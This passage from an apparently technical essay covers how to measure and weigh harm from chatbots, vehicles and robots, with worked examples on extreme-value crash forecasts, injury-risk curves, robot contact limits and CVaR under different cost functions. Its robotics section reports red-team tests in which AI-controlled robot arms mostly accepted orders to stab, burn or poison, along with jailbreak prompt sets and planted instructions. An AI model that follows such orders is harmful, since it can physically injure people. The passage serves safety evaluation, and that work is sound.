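Extrapolation needs a score with many levels, which encourages evaluators to choose harms whose severity is easy to grade. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare-event probabilities without access to a model's internals, using as few as 200 queries. They split a rare event into successive levels. If 10% of prompts pass the first level, 10% of those pass the second and 10% of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. This works well for the length of a reply, their measure of severity for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would be much harder to use for a failure such as deleting a customer's database, unless someone could define intermediate levels of severity. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that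 the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

An evaluator can therefore use a forecast of very long replies or offensive first words as evidence about dangerous instructions or sabotage only if there is reason to think that the same prompts cause both kinds of behavior.

Mild failures may sometimes be a useful early warning of severe ones. If long conversations wear down a model's refusals, for example, the model will probably comply with mild requests before severe ones. In the password experiment, reducing leaks in the first word also eliminated leaks later in the reply, but both involved the same secret and the same kind of attack. Developers often put extra safeguards around the most dangerous topics, so insults could be common while help with weapons is almost impossible. Conversely, an agent may have become polite and reliable in ordinary tasks but gained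 access to systems where its remaining mistakes do far more damage.

A high correlation between two harm scores in ordinary testing doesn't show that they would identify the same outputs as the most harmful. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a joint normal distribution. About 38% of the outputs in the worst 1% by one score are also in the worst 1% by the other. Among the worst one in a million, the overlap is only about 10%. Other joint distributions keep more of their overlap in the extremes, but an evaluator can't tell from the bulk of the data which kind applies.

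The best way to test whether a mild failure predicts a severe one is to find a system in which both are common enough to measure, such as an older model or a deliberately less safe version, and check whether the prompts with the highest mild scores also have the highest severe scores. Even then, the relationship may differ in the system under evaluation. A mild failure is more useful if it is a step toward the severe one. For an agent that might delete a customer's files, opening files without permission is a better choice than rudeness. Road-safety researchers study near misses for much the same reason when crashes are too rare to count. If no such step exists, the evaluator should label the forecast with what was measured, such as "offensive first words", and leave the rate of the severe failure blank.

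## Measuring harm from robots and vehicles

When a delivery robot hits someone's leg, its sensors can record the speed and force of the contact, and evaluators don't need a classifier to establish that a collision happened. They therefore start with better data than people who evaluate chatbots. But sensor readings don't put different incidents on a single scale of harm. A month of deliveries might include a bruised shin, a cracked phone, forty pedestrians who jumped out of the way and a cyclist whom the robot missed by a hand's width.

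### Success rates and the cost of failure

Robot developers mostly publish success rates. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models succeeded 96% of the time at picking metal brackets out of bins and sorting them for Mercedes-Benz production lines. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could be from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the range is about 95% to 97%.

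Even a precise success rate wouldn't show how much harm the failures caused, because a bracket placed in the wrong container and a bracket dropped on a worker's foot each count as one failure.

The same is true of simulated tests. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks for language models controlling a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. To succeed at watering plants, a model must give every pot at least 60 ml and spill no more than 20% of the water. The spill limit is the same whether the water lands on the floor or in a socket. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, but an evaluator measuring harm would also need to know what happened in the other 85 attempts.

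Partial credit can make this worse because it rewards progress, and a robot that lifts a dish and then drops it has arguably made more progress than one that never touched it.

### Time, speed and force

Road-safety researchers have long used *surrogate safety measures*, which describe how close two road users came to a crash. The most common is *time to collision* (TTC), the time until they would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car approaching a slower one ahead,

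$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a pedestrian leaves the patch 1.2 seconds before a car arrives, the PET is 1.2 seconds. PET requires no assumptions about what either road user would have done next, but it is known only afterwards. It can also make an emergency look safe, because a driver who brakes hard reaches the patch later, which increases the PET.

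Neither measure includes speed directly. Suppose two identical cars are each one second from a stationary obstacle, one travelling at 10 km/h and the other at 100 km/h. They have the same TTC, but the faster car has a hundred times the kinetic energy ($\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$).

*Required deceleration*, the steady braking needed to avoid the crash, does separate them. For a stationary obstacle it is

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

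where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ is its distance from the obstacle. The slower car needs 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. The faster one needs 13.9 m/s², which is beyond most cars even on a dry road. If its brakes can provide 8 m/s² and the driver reacts instantly, it still hits the obstacle at about 65 km/h.

Once a crash happens, the *change of speed on impact* is a better guide to injury than the speed of travel. If two vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide and move off together, the first one's speed changes by

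$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2} \times \text{closing speed}$$

When a 1,500 kg car hits an identical parked car at 50 km/h, each car's speed changes by 25 km/h. If the car hits a 75 kg pedestrian instead, the same calculation gives a change of about 2 km/h for the car and 48 km/h for the pedestrian.

Engineers usually measure contact force and pressure for robots that work beside people. Pressure is force divided by area, so a push that is harmless from a flat panel can be painful from a corner.

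| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | How soon a crash would happen on the present course | Speed, mass and who would be hit |
| Post-encroachment time | How narrowly two paths missed each other in time | Speed and emergency braking |
| Required deceleration | How hard someone must brake | Swerving, reaction time and the result of failing to stop |
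| Change of speed on impact | How violent a crash is for each party | Age, seat belts, the part of the body hit, and all near misses |
| Contact force and pressure | The load on the body where the robot touches it | Heat, falls, fright and whatever the robot is holding |

Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, review 56 sources on measuring risk at junctions and conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere. They propose keeping four things separate: how many people are exposed, how close a collision is, how severe it could be and how long the danger lasts. These are sensible terms for a cost function, but users must choose the weights themselves.

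The measurements can also be less reliable than they seem. Software that tracks road users from cameras or laser scanners tends to lose them, or confuse one with another, where they are negotiating who goes first. A system can therefore score well on ordinary tracking tests and still produce poor data about near misses. The results also depend on the formula used. Salah and colleagues cite a comparison in which TTC calculated along a single line differed by roughly 20% from a version that accounts for turning and the vehicles' shapes, even for dangerous values below 1.5 seconds.

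### Where a near miss begins

Researchers often treat a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds as a *conflict*, an encounter close enough to matter for safety. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this cutoff an engineering judgement and looks for a threshold in drivers' behaviour instead. The paper uses recorded traffic at a roundabout to model each driver as a mixture of routine and defensive driving, and estimates how the mixture changes as a collision comes closer.

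With ordinary time to collision (TTC), the sharpest changes came at about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds. A second analysis of the same data used a modified TTC that accounts for acceleration and the curve of the road. In the full dataset, it gave thresholds as high as 34 seconds, which makes no sense as the start of an emergency.

A measure that accounts for more of the physics may be a worse measure of danger. Al-Haideri and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because drivers can judge a simple closing speed but can't combine speed, acceleration and curvature in their heads. Another possible reason is noise, because small tracking errors become large ones when software calculates acceleration. A cutoff chosen for one measure also doesn't carry over to another.

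A behavioural threshold marks the point at which human drivers become defensive, so it may not suit driverless cars, which may react sooner or brake harder. A gap that is dangerous for a human driver could be routine for a driverless car, although the pedestrian in front of it may be just as frightened.

### From near misses to crashes

To turn near misses into a crash rate, researchers usually use extreme value theory, as forecasters of rare chatbot failures do. They take every conflict with a TTC below a threshold $u$, measure how far below it each one fell, and fit a curve called the *generalised Pareto distribution*. A crash is a conflict whose TTC reaches zero, so the chance that a conflict becomes a crash is

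$$R = \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far below the threshold conflicts typically fall, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get more extreme. When $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-u/\sigma}$. When the expression in brackets is zero or negative, $R$ is zero.

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3, $u/\sigma$ is 5. The answer then depends almost entirely on the shape:

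| Shape $\xi$ | Calculation | Chance of a crash per conflict | Crashes per 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.5^{-10}$ | 1.73% | 173 |
| 0 | $e^{-5}$ | 0.67% | 67 |
| −0.1 | $0.5^{10}$ | 0.10% | 10 |
| −0.2 | $0^{5}$ | 0% | 0 |

If the shape is negative, the curve ends $\sigma/|\xi|$ below the threshold. With a shape of −0.2, that distance is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 seconds, so the curve stops exactly where crashes would begin. The zero in the last row therefore comes from the fitted curve and is not evidence that the road is safe.

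An evaluator needs many conflicts to tell these shapes apart. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ conflicts. With 100 conflicts and a true shape of 0, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.2. If the scale is held fixed, shapes within that margin correspond to crash probabilities from zero to about 3%.

The method also assumes near misses and crashes have the same causes. Al-Haideri and colleagues point out that many close encounters are deliberate and under control, such as following another car closely at low speed. Crashes more often begin with someone failing to notice a hazard or reacting late. If most recorded conflicts are deliberate, the curve describes how confident drivers behave and may be of little use for predicting crashes.

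### Five junctions in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared predictions of this kind with police records for five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated a weekday rush hour at each junction five times, using a driving model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They fitted the curve both to the simulated conflicts from each run separately, averaging the results, and to the pooled conflicts from all five runs.

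These are the annual crash figures for four of the junctions:

| Junction | Recorded crashes (95% interval) | Prediction from separate fits | Prediction from pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Across all five junctions, the separate fits gave a prediction inside the interval every time, and the pooled fits did so three times.

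This success is weaker than it sounds, because the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes between them in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A prediction of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen inside all five intervals. A prediction of 1 crash a year everywhere would have had an average error of 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.61 for the separate fits and 0.56 for the pooled ones. But that prediction was chosen with hindsight, and it wouldn't have identified junction d as the most dangerous, which both kinds of fit did.

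The fitted shape parameters were unstable. At junction c, they ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five runs of the same simulated hour. The pooled curve for that junction ends at a time-to-collision of about 0.2 seconds, so the estimated probability of a crash is zero, but police recorded two crashes there in three years.

The step from conflicts to crashes per year also seems flawed. The expected number of crashes is the chance of a crash per conflict, times the number of conflicts per hour, times the hours in a year, but the formula Liu and colleagues print has no term for the number of conflicts. At junction d, their pooled curve gives a chance of roughly 0.35% per conflict, so 2.11 crashes a year would mean about 600 conflicts a year, or one every 15 hours. The simulation must have produced conflicts far more often, because five simulated hours supplied enough to fit a curve. Including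 the missing term would raise the predictions, but treating all 8,760 hours in a year as rush hour makes them too high. The two errors may partly cancel, so some of the agreement with the police records may be luck.

Counting crashes directly in the simulation gave implausibly high estimates. One crash at junction c scaled up to 1,752 a year, and 27 at junction d scaled up to 47,304. The driving model's training data contained many near misses but very few crashes, so the model had little chance to learn how people crash. An older simulator that follows fixed driving rules gave no usable predictions on its default settings.

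Even a perfect prediction of the number of crashes would not have shown how much harm they caused. The police records include everything from damaged bumpers to deaths, and there were too few crashes to separate them by severity.

### From a crash to an injury

An *injury-risk curve* supplies some of the missing severity. It gives the probability that a crash of a given violence causes an injury of at least a given level. A common form is the logistic curve,

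$$\Pr(\text{serious injury} \mid \Delta v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\,\Delta v)}}$$

Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from investigated crashes or from laboratory tests on dummies and human bodies. They generally count an injury as "serious" if it is grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), mainly by the threat to life.

Suppose $a$ is −6 and $b$ is 0.12 per km/h, and a fleet of vehicles has 1,000 crashes:

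| Change of speed | Crashes | Risk of serious injury | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 900 | 0.8% | 7.3 |
| 25 km/h | 90 | 4.7% | 4.3 |
| 50 km/h | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

The ten most violent crashes are 1% of the total but account for 30% of the expected serious injuries. A software update that prevented 100 of the mildest crashes would reduce the crash rate by 10% but prevent less than one serious injury.

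Energy alone would have been a poor substitute for the curve. Going from 25 to 50 km/h quadruples the energy but multiplies the risk of serious injury by more than ten. At higher speeds the risk levels off, because it can't exceed 100%.

These curves overstate the danger of low-speed crashes because harmless ones often go unreported. A curve for belted adults in cars won't fit an elderly pedestrian. The scale mostly measures the threat to life, so it gives little weight to chronic pain or a fear of crossing the road after a crash.

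Some governments put a price on injuries. The US Department of Transportation values a minor injury at 0.3% of a death and a critical one at 59.3%, so about 330 minor injuries count the same as one death. An evaluator can use these values as a cost function to calculate an average cost or a CVaR. But the figures are a convention for deciding which road projects to fund, and they include no entry for a pedestrian who was badly frightened but not touched.

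Injury rates for driverless cars generally rely on coarser categories. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. "Suspected serious injury" is a category from American police reports, so an officer at the roadside, rather than a doctor, usually decides whether an injury qualifies. A concussion that becomes apparent the next day may never be counted.

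The worst outcomes are the hardest to measure because they are rare. The United States recently had roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet has a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Minor injuries are common enough to give a precise rate much sooner, but a car that brakes early in city traffic could cause very few of them and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway.

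### Contact limits for collaborative robots

Factory robots traditionally worked behind fences. When they began sharing workspaces with people, engineers had to decide how hard a robot may touch somebody. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. It incorporated them into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in the 2025 revision.

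The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. The specification sets the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of those readings, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would have felt some pain at the limit.

The specification distinguishes between clamping, where the robot traps part of the body, and a brief blow from which the person can recoil. For most parts of the body, it allows twice as much force in a blow. It then converts force into speed by treating the body as a spring. If $F$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $\mu$ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the person, the highest permitted speed is

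$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\text{person}}}\right)^{-1}$$

For a blow to the chest, the specification uses a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg gives $\mu$ = 8 kg, so it may move at up to 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second.

People have agreed on a limit for contact with robots without agreeing on the cost of an injury. The limit is near the onset of pain, which is much easier to test on volunteers than injury, and it leaves a wide margin below serious harm. That makes it a good rule for designing a robot but a poor severity threshold for catastrophes. If a robot exceeds the limit once in 10,000 contacts, nearly all of the contacts over the limit may cause bruises or less. The evaluator would still need an injury-risk curve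 to estimate how many caused serious harm.

The volunteers were also healthy adults, whereas a robot in a nursery or a care home will touch people with a very different tolerance for force. The limits apply to contact with the robot's own body, so they are little help when it is carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil.

### Robots that follow instructions

A robot controlled by a language model can cause harm by misunderstanding a situation or obeying a bad order, even if every movement is slow and gentle. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in such robots, notes that older safety tests mostly scored written answers and had limited coverage of physical consequences. Newer tests take their definitions of harm from various sources.

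Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), starts with reports from US emergency departments, such as one about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turned the reports into short scenarios and proposed something a robot might do, such as telling the grandmother. Five people rated the severity of the most likely injury before and after the robot's action. The researchers dropped the scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much, which left 319.

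The hospital's diagnosis determined the kind of injury, and the raters judged its severity. The best models of 2025 identified the kind of injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, and correctly judged whether it was highly severe 88.7% of the time. They were worse at what matters most for a robot, with the top models scoring 74% on whether an action would reduce the danger and 66% on how severe the injury would be afterwards.

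These scores can't serve as failure rates. The raters called 139 of the 319 scenarios severe, a far higher share than any household would produce. Dropping the disputed cases removed the ones that would probably also be difficult for a robot.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 defines failure as breaking a rule. The model sees a picture and an instruction such as a 20 kg lifting limit, then points to the objects it may handle. Pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The measure is easy to check, but it treats an attempt to lift a heavy box the same as an attempt to pick up something scalding.

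A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, accompanied the release of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026). It tests whether a model chooses to act, check, ask for help or refuse when a task may exceed the robot's reach or strength. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which compares the available tests, finds that nobody has measured on real robots whether the whole system reacts in time. This gap is serious because a robot that correctly decides to stop can still cause a collision if it reacts too late.

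*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control robots in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The dangers include planted instructions and hazards that appear partway through a task. With the researchers' own safety system, four of the models caused no recorded harm on the physical robot. If each model attempted each of the 13 physical tasks once, that result would still be compatible with a harm rate of about 20%.

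Other tests measure how often models refuse harmful instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports on RoboHarm, in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms received deliberately hazardous instructions. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on four of the RoboHarm instructions, and four of the models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll.

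Refusal is a convenient proxy for harm because anyone can recognise it, but it can be wrong in both directions. A robot may accept an order to stab something but then drop the knife and hurt nobody, or it may refuse in words after it has already switched on the burner. The same people wrote the instructions and decided what counted as harm, and the attack on the doll put no real person at risk. The test is a useful measure of willingness, but estimating an injury rate from it requires several further assumptions.

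### How machines compare with text

Disagreement about what happened is a much smaller problem for robots and vehicles than for chatbots, because two force sensors on the same robot arm should nearly agree, whereas two judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot answer. Ratios between physical measurements are also meaningful, unlike ratios between most harm scores. For common kinds of injury, decades of crash investigations show how these measurements relate to the harm people suffer.

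Sampling is often harder, though. An evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question a million times overnight, but a million real deliveries take a fleet of robots and a lot of time. Simulation is cheaper, but it can be badly wrong in extreme cases, as the 47,304 simulated crashes in Leeds show. Resetting a simulation also undoes all the damage, so it provides no evidence about whether a robot could recover from its mistake.

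Unusual harms from robots are as hard to score as unusual harms from text. A home robot might give someone the wrong medicine, block a fire exit or let a toddler out of the front door. None of these involves a collision or much force, so none of the measures in the table of physical proxies would register them. The evaluator has to rely on human ratings, even though raters disagree.

The same sensors can't detect psychological harm. A robot that passes an elderly man at a legal distance may frighten him enough that he stops going out. Evaluators could ask people how they felt or measure how often they step aside, but both the answers and the behavior depend on what people are used to. Reports of frightened pedestrians in a town might fall after a year because the robots have improved, because residents have adapted, or because the most nervous residents have started to stay at home.

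Deliberate misuse makes it uncertain how robots will be used, as well as how much a failure would cost. Along with its November release, Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous orders to a robot as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The remaining 0.5% is a share of the testers' prompts, not of real orders. Most owners will never try to make a robot hurt anyone, but someone who does can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 39%.

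## Carrying uncertainty about the cost into the final number

Two systems can swap places in a safety ranking because someone changed the definition of harm, even if nobody disputes what either system did. Suppose people have graded 100,000 outputs from each of two chatbots:

| Grade | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99,000 | 99,620 |
| Mild | 900 | 300 |
| Moderate | 90 | 50 |
| Severe | 10 | 30 |

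If failure means moderate harm or worse, A fails 100 times and B fails 80, so B looks safer. If only severe harm counts, A fails 10 times and B fails 30, so A looks safer.

CVaR has the same problem. The worst 1% is 1,000 outputs, which for A means all its harmful outputs and for B means its 380 harmful outputs plus 620 harmless ones. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades of harm, A's CVaR is (900 + 180 + 30) / 1,000 = 1.11. Other weights give very different results:

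| Weights | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2:3 | 1.11 | 0.49 | B |
| 1:8:24 | 1.86 | 1.42 | B |
| 1:10:1,000 | 11.8 | 30.8 | A |

The middle row uses the weights that Wu and colleagues applied to medical errors. None of the three rows is obviously unreasonable, so an analyst who reports only one has chosen among them without telling the reader.

### How far a new definition can move the result

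A simple bound limits how much a failure rate can change. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates under two definitions of failure. Outputs that both definitions count as failures cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$p_1 - p_2 = \Pr(\text{only definition 1 counts it}) - \Pr(\text{only definition 2 counts it})$$

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so their difference can't be larger than their sum. The sum is the share of outputs that the two definitions label differently, so

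$$|p_1 - p_2| \le \Pr(\text{labels differ})$$

For system A, 90 outputs count as failures under "moderate or worse" but not under "severe", and the two rates differ by exactly 90 per 100,000. The bound is exact whenever one definition includes every output that the other includes. Otherwise, some of the differences cancel. For example, two definitions that each include 50 outputs, with none in common, give the same rate even though 100 outputs are classified differently.

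The failure rates under two definitions of failure can differ by at most the share of outputs on which the definitions disagree. An evaluator can estimate this bound by having people label one random sample under both definitions. The bound is weak for rare failures because it is absolute. Two definitions that agree on 99.9% of outputs can still give rates that differ by 0.1 percentage points, which is 100 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

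The bound also applies to comparisons between two systems. If changing the definition relabels a share $d_A$ of system A's outputs and $d_B$ of system B's, the gap between their rates changes by at most $d_A + d_B$. Here that is 90 + 50 = 140 per 100,000, while the gap under "moderate or worse" is 20, so the bound doesn't rule out a reversal in the ranking. If the gap had been 200, the ranking would have been the same under both definitions.

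For CVaR, the bound on the difference between two cost functions $C$ and $C'$ has the tail share $\alpha$ in the denominator:

$$|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C')| \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|C - C'|}{\alpha}$$

To see why, consider the share $\alpha$ of outputs that are worst under $C$. Their average cost under $C$ is the CVaR of $C$. Scoring them with $C'$ instead changes this average by at most $\mathbb{E}|C-C'|/\alpha$, even if the two functions disagree only on these outputs. Their average under $C'$ can't exceed the CVaR of $C'$, which is the average over the share $\alpha$ of outputs that are worst under $C'$. So the CVaR of $C$ is at most the CVaR of $C'$ plus $\mathbb{E}|C-C'|/\alpha$. Swapping the two functions gives the same bound in the other direction.

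In *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures*, Wang, Xu and Ma (2020) derive the same inequality for financial losses with and without noise in the data. The same algebra works for two cost functions applied to the same outputs.

CVaR divides by the tail share, so when that share is small, a small average difference between two cost functions can change the result a lot. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, an average difference of 0.0005 adds up to 50 points of harm across 100,000 outputs. The worst 0.1% is 100 outputs. If all 50 points fall within those 100, CVaR changes by 50 / 100 = 0.5. The two cost functions could produce this difference in CVaR even if they agreed exactly on 99.95% of outputs.

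System A reaches the bound. Changing the weights from 1:2:3 to 1:8:24 adds 6 to the cost of each of the 90 moderate harms and 21 to the cost of each of the 10 severe ones. That adds 750 points, or 0.0075 per output, and 0.0075 / 0.01 = 0.75, exactly the rise from 1.11 to 1.86. The bound is too pessimistic when two cost functions differ mainly in the costs they assign to trivial harms, because a difference can affect CVaR only if the output is in the worst share under at least one of the functions. People should regrade the outputs in those worst shares first.

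Researchers in finance have argued about whether this sensitivity is a defect. Wang and colleagues recount that value at risk meets a classical standard of robustness and CVaR does not. Krätschmer and colleagues replied that this standard practically requires a risk measure to ignore the tail. The example of the two chatbots supports this reply. For both chatbots, value at risk is 0 at the 1% level and the cost of one mild harm at the 0.1% level, however bad a severe harm is.

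### A table of definitions and a break-even weight

The simplest honest report is a table like the one above, with a row for each reasonable definition. The evaluator should choose the rows before seeing the results. Readers shouldn't count how many rows each system wins, since adding two more rows that weight severe harm heavily would change the tally without adding evidence.

For a choice between two systems, a *break-even weight* is usually more helpful. Choosing B instead of A means 600 fewer mild harms, 40 fewer moderate harms and 20 more severe ones. Dividing by 20, each additional severe harm comes with 30 fewer mild harms and 2 fewer moderate ones. If a mild harm costs 1 and a moderate one costs $m$, the two systems are equally bad when a severe harm costs

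$$s^* = 30 + 2m$$

When moderate harm has a weight $m$ of 8, the break-even weight for severe harm, $s^*$, is 46. B is safer if a severe harm is less than 46 times as bad as a mild one, and A is safer above that. The answer depends only slightly on $m$, since $s^*$ is 34 when $m$ is 2 and 50 when $m$ is 10.

People can use this result without assigning weights to anything. They only have to decide whether they would accept one additional severe harm to prevent 30 mild and 2 moderate ones. That question is still unpleasant, but the decision depends on it, and a manager can answer it without knowing what CVaR is.

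A break-even weight has sampling error. If the counts come from a single test of 100,000 outputs per system, the 95% interval around 46 is wide, from about 27 to 123, mainly because the counts of severe harms (10 and 30) are small. Weights of 24 and 1,000 lie outside the interval, so sampling error is unlikely to reverse the results for 1:8:24 and 1:10:1,000. Someone who thinks a severe harm is 60 times as bad as a mild one can't yet tell which system to prefer and would benefit from more testing.

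The method is awkward for comparing many systems, because each pair has its own break-even weight. It also treats all severe harms as equal. If A's 10 severe harms include a death and B's 30 are all broken wrists, the grades are too coarse, and changing the weight on "severe" won't fix that.

### An interval over all admissible cost functions

An evaluator can set constraints that every acceptable cost function must satisfy, instead of choosing a few functions, and report the lowest and highest results those constraints allow. Suppose everyone agrees that, with the cost of a mild harm set at 1, a moderate harm costs between 2 and 10, a severe harm costs between 3 and 1,000, and a severe harm never costs less than a moderate one. CVaR at 1% is then between 1.11 and 11.8 for A and between 0.49 and 30.8 for B. Raising the cost of a harm never lowers CVaR, so the lowest allowed costs give the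 bottom of each interval and the highest give the top.

These are not confidence intervals. Nobody has said that the middle of the range is likelier than the ends.

The intervals for A and B can overlap even when one is safer under every admissible cost function. Suppose people narrow the weight for a moderate harm to between 2 and 8, and the weight for a severe harm to between 10 and 24. A's CVaR is then between 1.18 and 1.86, and B's is between 0.70 and 1.42. These intervals overlap, but B is safer under every admissible cost function because the highest weight for severe harm, 24, is below the lowest break-even weight, 34. The overlap arises only from comparing A under one cost function with B under another.

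So the evaluator should report the interval for the difference in CVaR, with the same cost function applied to both systems. Under the narrow limits, B's CVaR is lower than A's by 0.20 to 0.72. Under the wide limits, it could be anywhere from 0.80 lower to 19.3 higher, and the evaluator has to say that the choice is unsettled.

### What testing can't reduce

Some evaluators would go further and give each cost function a probability. The *law of total variance* then splits the uncertainty in an estimated failure rate $\hat p$ into two parts:

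$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat p \mid C)]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid C])}_{\text{definition of harm}}$$

The sampling part of the uncertainty is how much the estimate would vary between repeated tests if everyone agreed on the cost function. The other part is how much the true rate varies from one cost function to another.

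Suppose an evaluator gives equal probability to "moderate or worse" and "severe" as the definition of failure. System A's rate per 100,000 outputs is 100 under "moderate or worse" and 10 under "severe". Each rate is 45 away from the average of 55, so the variance due to the definition is 45² = 2,025. When failures are rare, the sampling variance of their count is roughly the count itself, so with 100,000 outputs it averages (100 + 10) / 2 = 55.

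| Outputs tested | Variance from sampling | Variance from the definition | Standard deviation per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55 | 2,025 | 45.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 2,025 | 45.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2,025 | 45.0 |

Ten times as much testing reduces the standard deviation by only about 1%. The evaluator would do better to spend the money on finding out where people set the threshold. If people have good reasons for setting it in different places, the remaining variance reflects that disagreement, and no study will remove it.

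The average is a poor summary here. B's rates of 80 and 30 also average 55, so the two systems appear to tie, although their rates differ under both definitions.

### Using people's choices to rule out cost functions

Most people can't say how many times worse a severe harm is than a mild one, but they can often choose between two options. *Preference-robust* risk measures use such choices to narrow down the possible cost functions, then calculate the risk using the remaining function that makes it highest.

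*Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) develops the idea for *shortfall risk*, the least money somebody must add to an investment to make its expected loss acceptable. A regulator may have several loss functions in mind without knowing which one reflects its true attitude to risk. Zhang and Xu keep every function consistent with the regulator's answers about that attitude, whereas one common approach fits a single curve through them. If only a few functions remain, an analyst can calculate the risk under each and take the highest. If there are infinitely many, finding the highest risk is an optimisation problem, which Zhang and Xu show how to solve with linear programming when the functions take certain forms.

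The same approach works for the two chatbots. Fix the cost of a mild harm at 1 and a moderate one at 8, and suppose a severe one costs $s$, somewhere between 8 and 1,000. Before any questions, the worst possible CVaR is 11.6 for A and 30.7 for B. A member of the public then answers two questions:

1. *Would you rather have one mild harm for certain or a 1% chance of a severe one?* She takes the 1% chance. If she is minimising expected cost, then $0.01s \le 1$, so $s$ is at most 100.
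2. *Would you rather have one mild harm for certain or a 5% chance of a severe one?* She takes the mild harm. Then $0.05s \ge 1$, so $s$ is at least 20.

With $s$ between 20 and 100, the worst remaining cost function has $s = 100$, which gives a CVaR of 2.62 for A and 3.70 for B. The worst-case rule therefore favours A. But the break-even weight of 46 is still within the range, so we can't yet tell from her answers whether A is safer by her own standards. Her answer to a question with a probability of 1 in 46, or about 2.2%, would tell us.

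The calculation assumes that she takes probabilities at face value, and people tend to give small ones too much weight. *Cumulative prospect theory* is a model of choice that allows for this. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, test their method on a simulated person who gives a chance $p$ the weight

$$g(p) = \frac{p^{0.6}}{p^{0.6} + (1-p)^{0.6}}$$

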